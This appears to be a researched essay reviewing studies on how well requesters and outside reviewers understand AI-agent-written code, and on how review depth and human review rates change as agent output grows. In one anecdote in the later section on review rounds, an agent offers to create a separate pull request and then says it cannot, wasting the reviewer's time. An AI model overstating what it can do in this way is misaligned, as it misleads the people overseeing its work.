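On all these measures, generated code was closer to self-written code than to unseen code. But the difference in speed between self-written and generated code is uncertain. By the model's estimate, self-written code took about 22% less time than generated code, with a plausible range of 1% to 38%. The difference between generated and unseen code is much more certain. Generated code took an estimated 52% less time, with a plausible range of 40% to 62%.

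Oertel and colleagues estimate that finding an error took about 2.7 times as long in unseen code as in self-written code, which is 168% longer. At one point, however, they write that it took 268% longer in self-written code, which contradicts their estimates.

AI had generated two of the three unseen solutions, and the third came from Apache Commons Lang, an established library. Most participants in the unseen condition therefore read code that AI had written for somebody else, knowing only what it was supposed to do. This is close to the position of an outside reviewer who has read the request. One participant thought the unseen code was easier to follow than their own generated code because a person had written it, but AI had generated both.

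In unseen code, 17 of the 134 lines that participants marked as wrong were correct, compared with 4 of 116 in generated code (last row of the table). An outside reviewer who makes mistakes like these will ask for unnecessary changes, and somebody will have to spend time answering the requests or, worse, making the changes.

### Why the experiment may flatter the requester

Participants had already seen a correct version of their own two routines before the researchers planted the errors, so they could find some errors by remembering the original line. They said they had done so for 59.3% of the errors they found in self-written code and 34.3% of those in generated code.

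A requester who checks an agent's work usually can't find errors by remembering a correct version, because they never saw one. If Restore adds one to the counter where it should subtract one, the mistake is there from the start. Some participants would no doubt have found the same errors by reading, so the errors found from memory shouldn't be removed from the scores. But the requester's advantage over an outside reviewer is probably smaller in real reviews than in this experiment.

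Participants also had to do more work with the chatbot than they would with an agent. They spent an average of 14 and a half minutes on the generated routine, writing prompts, copying code into the project and running it, compared with nearly 25 minutes on the routine they wrote themselves. Five participants thought that making mistakes while programming had taught them where to look for errors later. Someone who types a one-sentence request and returns to a finished pull request gets none of this practice.

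Participants also took longer to find errors if more of their final code came from the chatbot, and if they had copied more of the task description into their prompts. This suggests that people who hand over most of the work learn less about the resulting code, but Oertel and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis, and weaker programmers may have relied on the chatbot more.

### When an agent edits the code

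In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of noughts and crosses with a five-by-five board. One group used an agent that edited their files directly and showed each change as a diff. The other group used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and offered only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

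The agent users finished faster and met more of the requirements. Everyone then answered questions about their own website and could see only short extracts of its code.

| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names and elements are in your code? | 70.1% | 79.3% |
| Which of these two equivalent extracts is yours? | 59.3% | 96.0% |
| What is this extract for? | 63.0% | 86.0% |
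| What would happen if this extract changed? | 74.1% | 75.0% |

Averaged over the four types of question, the agent users scored about 67% and the chatbot users about 84%.

The second row has the largest gap. Guessing would give 50%, so the agent users could barely tell their own code from an alternative that did the same thing. This hardly matters for review, because a reviewer has the code in front of them and doesn't need to recognise it. The gap in the third row is more worrying, because the agent users had the extract on screen and still did much worse at saying what it was for.

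The fourth type of question is closest to what a reviewer has to ask about a change, and the groups did equally well on it. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved but not its code. Some of the answers were also in the extracts. One question was about what would happen if the name the code uses to look up an element changed in one place but not in the other, and both places were on screen. A question about Restore's counter would be harder, because the end-of-session check would not be on screen.

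Agent users also had more code to understand, partly because they had completed more of the game. Their main program file averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 for chatbot users. This difference in length may explain some of the gap in comprehension, although how much of the game a student had completed was a poor predictor of their comprehension score.

In a final task, both groups had 20 minutes to add features to their own game with only the chatbot to help. They did about equally well. Balepur and colleagues estimate that the agent users gained about 18 percentage points from starting with better code and lost about 20 because they understood it less well. These estimates rest on correlations within the experiment, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. It still shows how a team that checks only whether the next change works could miss a loss of understanding.

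### Does reading the diffs help?

The agent users could review each change before accepting it, and their habits differed. Students who sometimes skipped this step by typing a new prompt, which accepted the previous changes automatically, averaged 61.5% on the comprehension questions. Those who accepted all the changes with one click averaged 66.4%, and those who accepted them file by file averaged 77.7%. (Some students did more than one of these and count in each.)

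These results do not establish that careful review restores most of the lost understanding. Only six students accepted changes automatically, and only seven reviewed them file by file. The second group had also scored higher on a web programming test before the experiment, 71% against 60%. The pattern remained when Balepur and colleagues allowed for this difference, but they call the analysis exploratory. Even the students who went file by file scored lower than the average chatbot user.

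Clicking "Accept" on each file also doesn't mean that somebody read it. Some agent users said they felt no need to review the changes because they could see the game working. Nobody had told the participants that questions would follow, so the low scores mostly reflect what people pick up while getting a task done. A reviewer who sets out to judge the code might learn more from the same diffs.

### Experiments that found no overall difference

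Two experiments in larger projects didn't find the same loss. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) asked 15 graduate students to add two similar features to an unfamiliar web application of 3,818 lines. The students had up to 30 minutes for each feature, working first without AI and then with GitHub Copilot. They passed an average of 7.2 of the 13 tests with Copilot and 4.2 without it. They scored 48% on questions about the application after using Copilot and 52% after working without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

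Everyone worked without Copilot first, then with it. By the second round they had spent half an hour in the same application, which should have raised their scores, though they may also have been tired. Copilot could therefore have lowered their scores even though the two rounds came out similar.

The students who understood the application better after using Copilot went from writing code to looking at code 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for the others. They spent 8% of their time reading Copilot's responses, while the others spent 24%. One student passed all 13 tests by copying and pasting Copilot's first solution, but scored 5 out of 15 on the questions. Qiao and colleagues point out that these differences don't prove that going back to the code improves understanding, because people who understand more may also check more.

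*Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) studied 21 students as they added user registration to an online shop with nearly 250 files. Eleven could use ChatGPT and ten couldn't. Afterwards, the students sketched how the relevant parts of the system fitted together and answered questions about details. The average comprehension score was 0.59 out of 1 for those with ChatGPT and 0.62 for those without.

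Alakmeh and colleagues argue that these averages hide large differences between people. They sorted the students into three groups according to how much they depended on AI:

| Group | Students | Comprehension score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sufficient: could understand, plan and write the change alone | 3 | 0.73 |
| Understanding-gated: understood and planned it, but leaned on AI to write it | 10 | 0.76 |
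| AI-steered: let AI lead throughout | 8 | 0.36 |

Four of the five AI-steered students who had ChatGPT finished the task. None of the eight completed a similar second task, in which nobody was allowed to use AI.

The groups are useful as a description, but the scores are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers used the students' sketches and answers both when assigning groups and when scoring comprehension, so low scores in the AI-steered group are partly built into its definition. Three of that group's eight members also didn't have AI during the first task, so their poor understanding can't have come from using it there.

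### Why the results differ

A fifth experiment, *More Code, Less Understanding?*, helps to explain the disagreement. Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues had 69 students, researchers and professional developers (14 of them professionals) do one programming task with AI and another without. After each task, participants answered questions about the code they had just written or generated, with the code in view. The median participant got 87.5% right after using AI and 100% after working without it. In a statistical model that adjusted for the task and the person, using AI lowered the chance of a correct answer by about six percentage points.

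The five experiments used different tests, so the scores in one row of this table can't be compared with those in another:

| Experiment | What participants had to understand | More AI help | Little or no AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oertel and colleagues | Their own new code | 80% | 88.5% |
| Balepur and colleagues | Their own new code | 67% | 84% |
| Martin-Lopez and colleagues | Their own new code | 87.5% | 100% |
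| Qiao and colleagues | An existing application | 48% | 52% |
| Alakmeh and colleagues | An existing application and their change to it | 59% | 62% |

Understanding clearly fell only where people were tested on their own new code. This makes sense because people have to think about every line of a routine they write by hand, but not of one they generate. Writing a feature by hand teaches them less about the rest of the application than about the feature itself. The students in Qiao and colleagues' experiment got about half of the questions wrong even without Copilot, so they had less understanding to lose.

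This explanation is discouraging for a reviewer because it implies that a requester who had written Restore by hand might have known the new lines better, but might still not have known about the end-of-session check.

Sample size is another possible explanation, since the two experiments that found no overall difference were also the smallest. In Alakmeh and colleagues' experiment, scores varied so much within each group of ten or eleven that a true gap of 17 points, like the one between agent and chatbot users, could easily have gone undetected. Its finding of "no significant difference" is therefore inconclusive.

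The comparison groups differed too. Balepur's chatbot users had AI help that still made them write the code. Alakmeh's ChatGPT users could paste in whole solutions or ask for explanations, and they did both. An average over people who use AI as a tutor and people who let it do the work may show no effect even if the second group learns very little. In all of the experiments that examined working habits, people who handed over more of the work tended to understand less. None of these experiments assigned the habits at random, so differences in ability could explain some of this.

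### The requester

Agent code is more familiar to the person who requested it than a stranger's code would be. In an experiment by Oertel and colleagues, participants found more errors in generated code than in code they had not seen before, and found them about twice as fast. They had read the task intending to solve it, tried the generated code and sometimes repaired it, although they had not designed it.

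How much of this familiarity carries over to work with an agent depends on what the requester does. A requester who rewrites the agent's plan, tries the command and corrects it twice is probably at least as familiar with the code as those participants were, while one who copies a request into the prompt and merges the result knows little beyond what the code is for. Nine of the people whom Oertel and colleagues interviewed said that generated code usually feels more like unknown code to them, and one said that "both were simply code that I had to understand from scratch".

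The experiments also tested people within a couple of hours of producing the code. A requester who returns to Restore six months later will have forgotten much of it. People also forget code they wrote by hand, and the experiments did not compare how quickly they forget each kind.

### The outside reviewer

The comparison with a stranger's code fits an outside reviewer well. In the unseen condition, people in roughly this position missed a third of the errors, even though each routine was short and they knew there were errors.

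The evidence can't show whether an agent's code is more or less familiar to such a reader than a human stranger's code. Testing this would require giving readers unseen solutions to the same task, some written by agents and some by people. Oertel and colleagues had only one human-written solution, and it was for a different task from the generated ones. Temkulkiat and colleagues found that agents and people use a similar mix of language constructs, but this is only weak evidence that the difference in familiarity is small.

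Requesters and outside reviewers therefore need separate predictions. Findings about maintainers who inherit a program should apply fairly directly to outside reviewers. For requesters, these findings are better treated as a worst case. The less a requester took part, the closer their situation is to that worst case.

### How an agent differs from a human stranger

Even when agent code is as hard to read as a stranger's, an outside reviewer can usually ask the person who requested the change what it should do, for example whether users should be able to restore contacts from earlier sessions. A maintainer who inherits code may not have anyone to ask, because the previous maintainer may have left years ago.

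But a requester who can confidently state the goal may not be able to explain the counter line. A human author usually could, because they had to work out how to get from the goal to that line.

The remaining two differences are inferences, since none of the experiments tested them, and one concerns the author's habits. Reviewers who work with the same colleagues for years learn that one of them forgets to handle empty lists and another never writes a line without a reason, and they adjust their reading to match. Even a maintainer who has never met a program's author can learn those habits from a few thousand lines of code. If Delete's author was careful everywhere else, the counter probably has a purpose.

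Reviewers can infer less from knowing that an agent wrote the code than from knowing which colleague did. An agent often imitates the code around it, so a line in Restore may reflect the habits of whoever wrote Delete. Its own habits can also change with a new model release. Regular users may still learn an agent's usual mistakes, perhaps quickly, because they see so much of its code. The difference is therefore largest for reviewers who are used to colleagues' work and only occasionally see agent code, and small for those who review strangers' contributions.

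Inherited code also differs from agent code in that it has usually been in use. If Delete has run every day for five years, its oddest line probably does no serious harm, so a maintainer who can't explain the line has good reason to leave it alone. That reason doesn't apply to the same line in Restore, which has no such history.

One advantage of the lack of history is that nothing depends on new code yet. A reviewer can reject Restore, or ask for a version that omits the counter line, without breaking anything for users. Removing a strange line from an old program is riskier. The same advantage applies to a human colleague's new pull request, so the difference is more between review and maintenance than between agents and people.

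### Small tasks and older models

The experiments did not closely resemble a team's daily review of agents' work. Most participants were students. Oertel and colleagues tested code one routine at a time, with no surrounding program to explore, and several of their participants expected the disadvantage of generated code to grow with the size of the task. Only Balepur and colleagues clearly studied an agent that edited files itself, and none of the five teams asked participants to decide whether to merge a pull request.

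The models were also much weaker than those in use in late 2026. Oertel and colleagues used Qwen3-32B, a model small enough to run on their own equipment, with its reasoning mode switched off. When they gave it only the description of the grading task, it got the task wrong in all ten trial runs. Balepur and colleagues used GPT-4.1, and Alakmeh and colleagues the free version of ChatGPT with GPT-4o.

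A stronger model could leave requesters with less understanding. Participants who had to find out why the grading routine failed learned something about it, and they would have learned less from a model that got it right the first time. The results of Martin-Lopez and colleagues offer some evidence for this. AI helped most with writing a set of automated tests. The median student completed the whole task with AI, but less than half of it without. Understanding also fell most on this task. Students who had used AI answered 55% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 93% for the others. Only 12 students did the task, though, and in another group, using AI made almost no difference to the answers.

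Stronger models could also have the opposite effect, since Oertel and colleagues point out that the output of such models might be closer to what developers expect. Eight of their participants blamed their poorer understanding on generated code that was too complex or didn't look like what they would have written. Balepur and colleagues found that agent users understood their code better when it was shorter and had fewer comments, so an agent that wrote concise code might make the requester's job easier.

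Having fewer repairs to make seems to affect requesters more than tidier code does, because people have to read code to repair it, whereas tidy code only helps those who choose to read it. This is a judgement, since none of these experiments compared a weaker model with a stronger one on the same task. People may also respond to better models by asking for larger changes, which would leave them knowing less about each line, or they may spend the time they save on review.

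Outside reviewers never took part in the repairs, so they have no knowledge from that work to lose. Better models can affect them only through the code, its description and the size of the change. If requesters do less and less of the work, their knowledge of a change will become closer to an outside reviewer's, and the findings about strangers' code will apply to both.

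## What the research predicts about review depth

Review depth is how complete a reviewer's mental model of a change is when they decide on it. A reviewer who starts out knowing little about the change can still understand it well if they read enough. A shallow review of Restore might cover only the line that clears the deleted mark, while a deep one would also cover the counter, the end-of-session check and which contacts users can restore.

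Researchers have seldom measured review depth, but they have watched good reviewers decide how much to read. Those observations, together with older theories of program comprehension, support testable predictions about reviewing agent code.

### How experienced reviewers limit a review

The best observations come from a study by Gonçalves and colleagues, who recorded ten experienced reviewers thinking aloud through 25 real reviews. The study wasn't about code written by agents, so applying its findings to that code is an inference.

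The researchers used these sessions to build the Code Review Comprehension Model, which extends Letovsky's account of how readers form a mental model. In this model, reviewers add a mental model of the change to their existing one of the whole system, and use both to reach a decision. Reviewers usually begin by building context from the title, description and linked issues. They then inspect the code, which can include running it and joining the discussion, and finally accept the change, comment on it or ask for revisions.

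Reviewers didn't always try to understand everything. Gonçalves and colleagues distinguish four scopes:

- In a full review, the reviewer comes to understand the whole change.
- In a focused review, they look at certain aspects of it, such as the overall rationale or the areas they know best.
- In a partial review, they read only some sections, sometimes because they stop early.
- In a shallow review, they understand the change superficially and rely on other evidence, such as passing tests or another reviewer's expertise.

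One team lead said of the last of these, "If the PR is really really big, I trust in the CI." (A PR is a pull request, and CI, or continuous integration, automatically builds and tests each change.) A limited scope can also be temporary. Some reviewers left questions open for a later round, and one, on his third round with a pull request, skipped any file that had no comments.

Reviewers mostly read small changes linearly, in the order the tool displayed them. The largest change read this way had 176 lines in six files, though that figure describes this sample and isn't a general threshold. With larger changes, some reviewers divided the change into chunks, for example by reading one commit at a time. Others sorted it by difficulty, either reading the easy parts first or starting with the core of the change and following how the rest used it. One reviewer also started from the core of a smaller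 change, which had 79 lines spread over 12 files.

Reviewers counted automatically generated files among the easy parts. That is sensible for a file that a fixed program produces the same way every time. Treating an agent's code as equally easy would be a mistake, but the study can't show whether anyone does.

### Expected and ideal solutions

Reviewers also compared the change with an expected solution and an ideal solution. The expected solution is what the reviewer thinks the change will contain, based on its description, earlier comments or an agreement with the author. The ideal solution is the best one the reviewer can think of.

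For Restore, a reviewer might expect code that clears the deleted mark, lets users select a deleted contact and lowers the counter, while their ideal might have no counter. A change can fall short of the ideal and still be acceptable. One participant did not agree that a solution was better but accepted it because it solved the problem and added no technical debt.

Reviewers can finish quickly when a change matches the solution they expected. One participant said, "This is pretty much what I expected to see," before approving a change. This is efficient if the expectation came from the reviewer's own knowledge or a discussion with the author, but a match is much weaker evidence that the code is correct if the expectation came from the agent's description.

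### When reviewers stop

Von Mayrhauser and Vans wrote that programmers keep matching code to what they know until they believe they understand it. Gonçalves and colleagues saw participants stop reviewing code for much the same reason. They finished once they had checked the parts they thought necessary, reached the understanding they wanted and dealt with any open comments. Some also stopped because they ran out of time or energy, or felt further comments would add little.

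The rule depends on whether readers think they understand the code, and they may be wrong. A reviewer who mistakenly decides that Restore's counter line "counts changes, like Delete" has no open question and can stop reading. This leads to a shorter review than if the reviewer couldn't explain the line and so had a reason to continue.

Diomidis Spinellis, one of Gonçalves's co-authors, argues that agents make this problem worse. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026), he points out that programmers who change unfamiliar code themselves will probably fail if they don't understand it first. Reviewers get no such check on their understanding when they approve an agent's change that has passed its tests, so they can accept it mistakenly believing they understand it.

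The reviewer then has to judge their own understanding, and Spinellis cites psychological research suggesting that people do this badly. In the Dunning-Kruger effect, people with little skill overestimate their ability, because judging a performance takes the same skill as producing it. In studies of the illusion of explanatory depth, people thought they understood devices such as can openers and photocopiers in far more detail than they did. They overrated their grasp of explanations more than their knowledge of facts or procedures. Spinellis also mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much and check them less.

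Findings about photocopiers may not apply to pull requests, but there is some direct evidence from programming. Kaufman and Murali's participants were about as confident when they misjudged AI-written assertions as when they judged them correctly.

Spinellis somewhat overstates how well writing code tests understanding. The maintainer who copied the counter line in 1986 wrote a restore command without knowing what the counter was for. The missing check isn't unique to agents' code either, since approving a colleague's code doesn't test the reviewer's understanding. But with an agent's code, there may be no person who had to get it working, as the colleague did.

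Some people inside AI companies say they have largely stopped reading code. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore. To replace that missing check, they propose that the people responsible for a piece of work explain it to an independent auditor without help from AI. If those people couldn't explain it, its development would pause until they could. The audit is only a proposal, but it would measure review depth far better than a record of who clicked "Approve".

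### Prediction: people who helped frame the task will understand more in the same time

Somebody who helped decide what Restore should do already has an expected solution when they open the diff. They can spend their time comparing that solution with the code, whereas other reviewers must first work out what the change is for. Several of the reviewers Gonçalves and colleagues observed stressed that agreeing on a solution with the author beforehand saved them a lot of time. In two of the 25 reviews, people knew enough to skip the context-building stage. The requester's advantage over a stranger in Oertel and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this, although the requesters had also produced the code.

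The prediction applies only when review times are equal, because people with clear expectations may stop sooner. To test it, researchers could have some developers help write a request and give others the finished text. Everyone would then review the same agent-written change for the same length of time and answer questions about what it does and what it affects. If those who helped write the request did no better than the others, the prediction would be wrong.

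Their advantage may not extend to every kind of question. Someone who asked for Restore without thinking about earlier sessions is unlikely to look for problems involving those sessions, however well they know what the command is for.

Many agent pull requests in Agarwal and colleagues' sample were examined only by the requester. If the prediction is right, these pull requests had a well-prepared reader, but repository data can't settle the matter because they don't show how much the requester read.

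### Prediction: depth will fall as changes grow

Reading time grows roughly with the length of a change, but the time a reviewer has available usually doesn't. Gonçalves and colleagues saw people respond to large changes by narrowing the scope of their review. Since depth means completeness, a reviewer may learn more from a 1,000-line change than from a 50-line one and still have reviewed the larger change less deeply.

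Researchers could test this by planting the same error in a small change and in a large one, and letting reviewers decide how long to spend on each. The prediction fails if reviewers find the error equally often in both and can explain the surrounding code equally well.

Experiments on human-written code support this prediction. In *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022), participants reviewed a change containing two defects they hadn't been told about, while the software recorded which files were on their screens. According to a summary by Gonçalves and colleagues, reviewers left fewer comments the later a file appeared and were worse at finding defects in the files shown last. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (Davila and Nunes, 2021) also reports evidence that larger and more complex changes harm reviewers' performance.

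Older repository studies have less uniform findings. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites one in which the proportion of useful comments fell as a change touched more files. In another, which covered two open-source projects, larger tasks led to more changes during review in one of them. The two results are compatible because a long change can attract more comments in total and still get less attention per line.

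The most detailed figures on the size of agent-written changes come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which covers 196,212 pull requests at one software company. After the chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI, the median pull request that the company labelled as AI-authored changed 66 lines, compared with 41 for the others. If reviewers examine larger changes less thoroughly, as predicted, this difference alone should make reviews of AI-authored changes somewhat shallower.

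However, among changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, the AI-authored ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. There is no sign in these figures that people skim an agent's change more than a human change of the same length. The figures don't test the effect of length, because the changes compared were similar in size.

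### Prediction: reviewers will miss more errors that depend on distant code

An error is local if a reader can recognise it from the diff alone, as with a reversed condition. Judging Restore's counter line also requires code from outside the diff. Reviewers are likely to miss errors of this second kind more often than local ones, because the diff shows only half of a scattered plan and they stop reading once that half seems to make sense.

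A fair test would use pairs of errors that people find equally easily when all the relevant code is on screen. Reviewers would then be shown only a normal diff, but could open the rest of the project. If they still caught both kinds equally often, the prediction would be wrong.

Davila and Nunes describe two studies of human-written code. In one, defects were hard to find when recognising them required information spread throughout the software. In the other, reviewers with greater working memory capacity were better at finding such defects. This fits the idea that these defects are hard to find because a reviewer has to hold several pieces of code in mind at once. Greater memory capacity only helps, however, if the reviewer opens the files that contain those pieces.

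Farrag measured how often reviewers refer to code outside a change. A program took the names in 92,042 review comments on agent pull requests and checked whether they matched existing items elsewhere in the project. At least one name matched in 6.5% of the comments. On one pull request, an agent had changed some documentation, and a reviewer recommended describing a different function, defined in a file the agent hadn't touched.

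Comments that named something outside the change were more common in larger projects. Each tenfold increase in the number of code files raised the odds by about 35%. If 6% of comments did this in a project with 300 files, about 8% would in a project with 3,000. Further analysis suggested that most of the increase happens between small and medium-sized projects. Farrag found a similar pattern for human pull requests and no robust difference between human and agent pull requests.

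These figures show that some reviewers use knowledge from beyond the diff. But they don't measure how many distant errors reviewers miss, because nobody knows how many of the other comments should have mentioned outside code. The program also fails to detect many references, so the true share is probably higher than 6.5%. A reviewer can also check the end-of-session code, find no problem and never mention it.

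### Prediction: comments will concern local form more than purpose

Reviewers can see an unclear name or clumsy code in the diff, but to question a line's purpose, they need some idea of what it should achieve. Familiar-looking code also gives them little reason to ask about its purpose. Human reviewers will therefore probably comment on the form of agent code more often than on its purpose.

This pattern would not be surprising, because it is common in reviews of human-written code. Farrag cites a 2009 study by Mäntylä and Lassenius in which most of the defects reviewers found affected how easy the code was to understand and change rather than what it visibly did.

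Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) provide the best comparison between agent and human code in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*. They collected 278,790 review conversations attached to specific code in 300 open-source projects, and used a language model to classify the first comment in each. About half of people's opening comments, on either kind of code, suggested improvements to qualities such as clarity, style or structure. Questions about context, reasons or intentions made up 31% of opening comments on human code but only 17% on agent code.

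So form was well ahead of purpose, and the gap was wider when an agent had written the code. The reasons are less clear. Reviewers may find agent code easier to understand, or they may think it pointless to ask an agent why it did something. They do seem to give agents more instructions. On agent code, 32.6% of comments made a suggestion without asking a question or pointing out a weakness, compared with 11.7% on human code.

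Zhong and colleagues classified code by the account that opened the pull request. Farrag notes that many agent pull requests come from a developer's account, so the human group may include some agent code, which would make the comparison less accurate.

The result in Haider and Zimmermann's *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026) looks less favourable to the prediction. They sorted about 19,000 comments on agent pull requests into 12 themes. The largest theme, with 38.5% of the comments, covered functional correctness, logic and feature development. Restructuring accounted for 14%, documentation for 11.4% and style for 10.3%, or about 36% together.

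However, Haider and Zimmermann don't mention removing comments written by AI reviewers, and there were probably many. The comments they studied come from the same 33,596 agent pull requests that Duma and colleagues examined, and in that study AI agents had written 72% of the review comments. The themes may therefore reflect what AI reviewers notice more than what people notice. The largest theme is also very broad, since a comment about logic can concern one wrong condition and have nothing to do with why the code exists.

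Even a perfect classification of comments would measure review depth only indirectly, because a reviewer might think hard about a change's purpose, find nothing wrong and comment only on a misspelt name.

### How often people review agent code

The predictions assume that somebody is reading the change, and often there is no record that anybody did. Duma and colleagues' text puts the share of reviewed agent pull requests with both human and AI reviewers at 40.34%, but with that figure the shares add up to more than 100%. The shares below are calculated from the paper's counts:

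| Who reviewed | Pull requests | Share of those reviewed | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents only | 7,625 | 58.8% | 22.7% |
| People only | 1,316 | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Both | 4,034 | 31.1% | 12.0% |
| Nobody on record | 20,621 | – | 61.4% |

People took part in about 41% of the reviews but only 16% of all the pull requests. The choice of projects accounts for much of this (see the opening section).

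The figures also cover only an early period, up to July 2025. Agarwal and colleagues followed a different set of public projects for longer. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent pull requests that these projects merged had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the figure for human pull requests, about 14%. Agarwal and colleagues contrast this with Yu and colleagues' finding that individual reviewers approved more agent code and commented less over time. Both findings could be true, since projects can review a larger share of their changes while each reviewer looks less closely.

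At the company that He and colleagues studied, human review became less common. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. People apparently did as much detailed reviewing as before, and either approved the extra changes without comment or left them to AI reviewers.

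Bodkin and colleagues found a similar trend in leading open-source AI projects, where human review comments per line of code fell as output grew. This measure falls whenever the amount of code grows faster than the number of comments, even if people read every line.

### Where the 11.8% comes from

According to a widely repeated figure, reviewers go through 11.8% more review rounds when the code is AI-generated (for example, in Rahman, Alam and colleagues, *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 2026). This seems to suggest that people review agent code more thoroughly than human code.

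Zhong and colleagues got the 11.8% figure by counting comments. When people reviewed human-written code, the average conversation about a piece of code had 1.76 comments. An increase of 11.8% brings this to about 1.97, or one extra comment in every five conversations.

The count includes the agent's own replies. About two-thirds of the conversations about agent code continued after the reviewer's opening remarks, with the agent answering and the person often responding. In one conversation of 16 turns, an agent offered to move part of its work into a separate pull request. When the reviewer asked where the pull request was, the agent said it couldn't create one. The reviewer wished the agent had said so before offering. Exchanges like this take up people's time without teaching them anything about the code.

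In contrast, He and colleagues counted rounds of review for each pull request and found no difference between AI-authored changes and others. The 11.8% is therefore evidence that conversations with agents are slightly longer, but we can infer very little from it about review depth.

### Why missing comments don't prove missing understanding

Most of these figures are based on comments because reading leaves no record. Duma and colleagues classed every pull request without comments as unreviewed, including any that someone had read carefully and approved without commenting. They acknowledge that they could not distinguish these from pull requests that nobody had reviewed.

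A good reviewer can make few comments, and reviewers work faster when they know the project. One technical lead in Gonçalves and colleagues' study went through a change without stopping to think, because she reviewed every change to that project and knew the code extremely well. She said something completely new could take her an hour.

A review comment doesn't prove that the reviewer understood the change. Duma and colleagues count remarks like "lgtm" (looks good to me) as human review, though a person can write that without opening the diff. A thoughtful question may even show that the reviewer doesn't understand the change yet.

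An increase in reviews without comments is still some evidence that reviewers understand less of what they review. Reviewers at He and colleagues' company suddenly had twice as many changes to deal with, and it's unlikely that they understood all the additional ones as well as before and just had nothing to say about them. To measure the loss of understanding, researchers would have to ask reviewers, soon after they approved a change, what it does and what else it affects.

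### When a shallow review is reasonable

A shallow review can be good enough, because deeper reading takes time and helps only if it reveals a problem that nothing else would have caught before it did harm. Suppose another 30 minutes of reading would reveal such a problem in one change out of 50. Finding each problem would then take an average of 25 hours. That time is well spent if the problem would have destroyed customers' data, but not if it would only have caused an unnecessary save.

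Good automated tests strengthen the argument, because they leave fewer problems for people to find. Low stakes also strengthen it, as with a script that someone will run once and delete. A participant in Gonçalves and colleagues' study said that not much can go wrong in a single line of code, and that the tests would have caught most of it.

Two studies suggest that lighter review hasn't caused obvious damage so far. At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly while human review became rarer. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with as many merged human ones from popular Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely as people's changes to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically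 significant.

Neither result shows that reviewers could safely read less. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared only merged changes, so reviewers had already had the chance to reject or repair the worst ones. Agents also worked mostly on repetitive, well-defined tasks, which may carry less risk. According to He and colleagues, counts of undone changes miss many defects. A team can't undo a mistake nobody has noticed, and a problem like the one in Restore's counter could stay hidden for years.

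The calculation also leaves out what the reviewer learns. If a team always skips the deeper reading because no single change justifies it, its members may end up unable to explain the program, which is how cognitive debt builds up.

Many practitioners favour a compromise. In the blog posts and forum discussions that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, some recommended matching review to risk, with people approving only the important changes and automated checks handling the routine ones. Similarly, respondents to Rahman and colleagues' survey of 239 practitioners were more willing to spend time on an AI-written pull request if it had a limited scope, a reason grounded in the project, evidence beyond the automated checks, and somebody who would take responsibility for it after merging.

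Sorting changes by risk works only if somebody can recognise the risky ones, which may take a fairly deep review. Restore would look routine under almost any such policy, since it adds a few lines to one file and passes its tests. The version that subtracts one from the counter would also look routine, even though it can lose users' changes.
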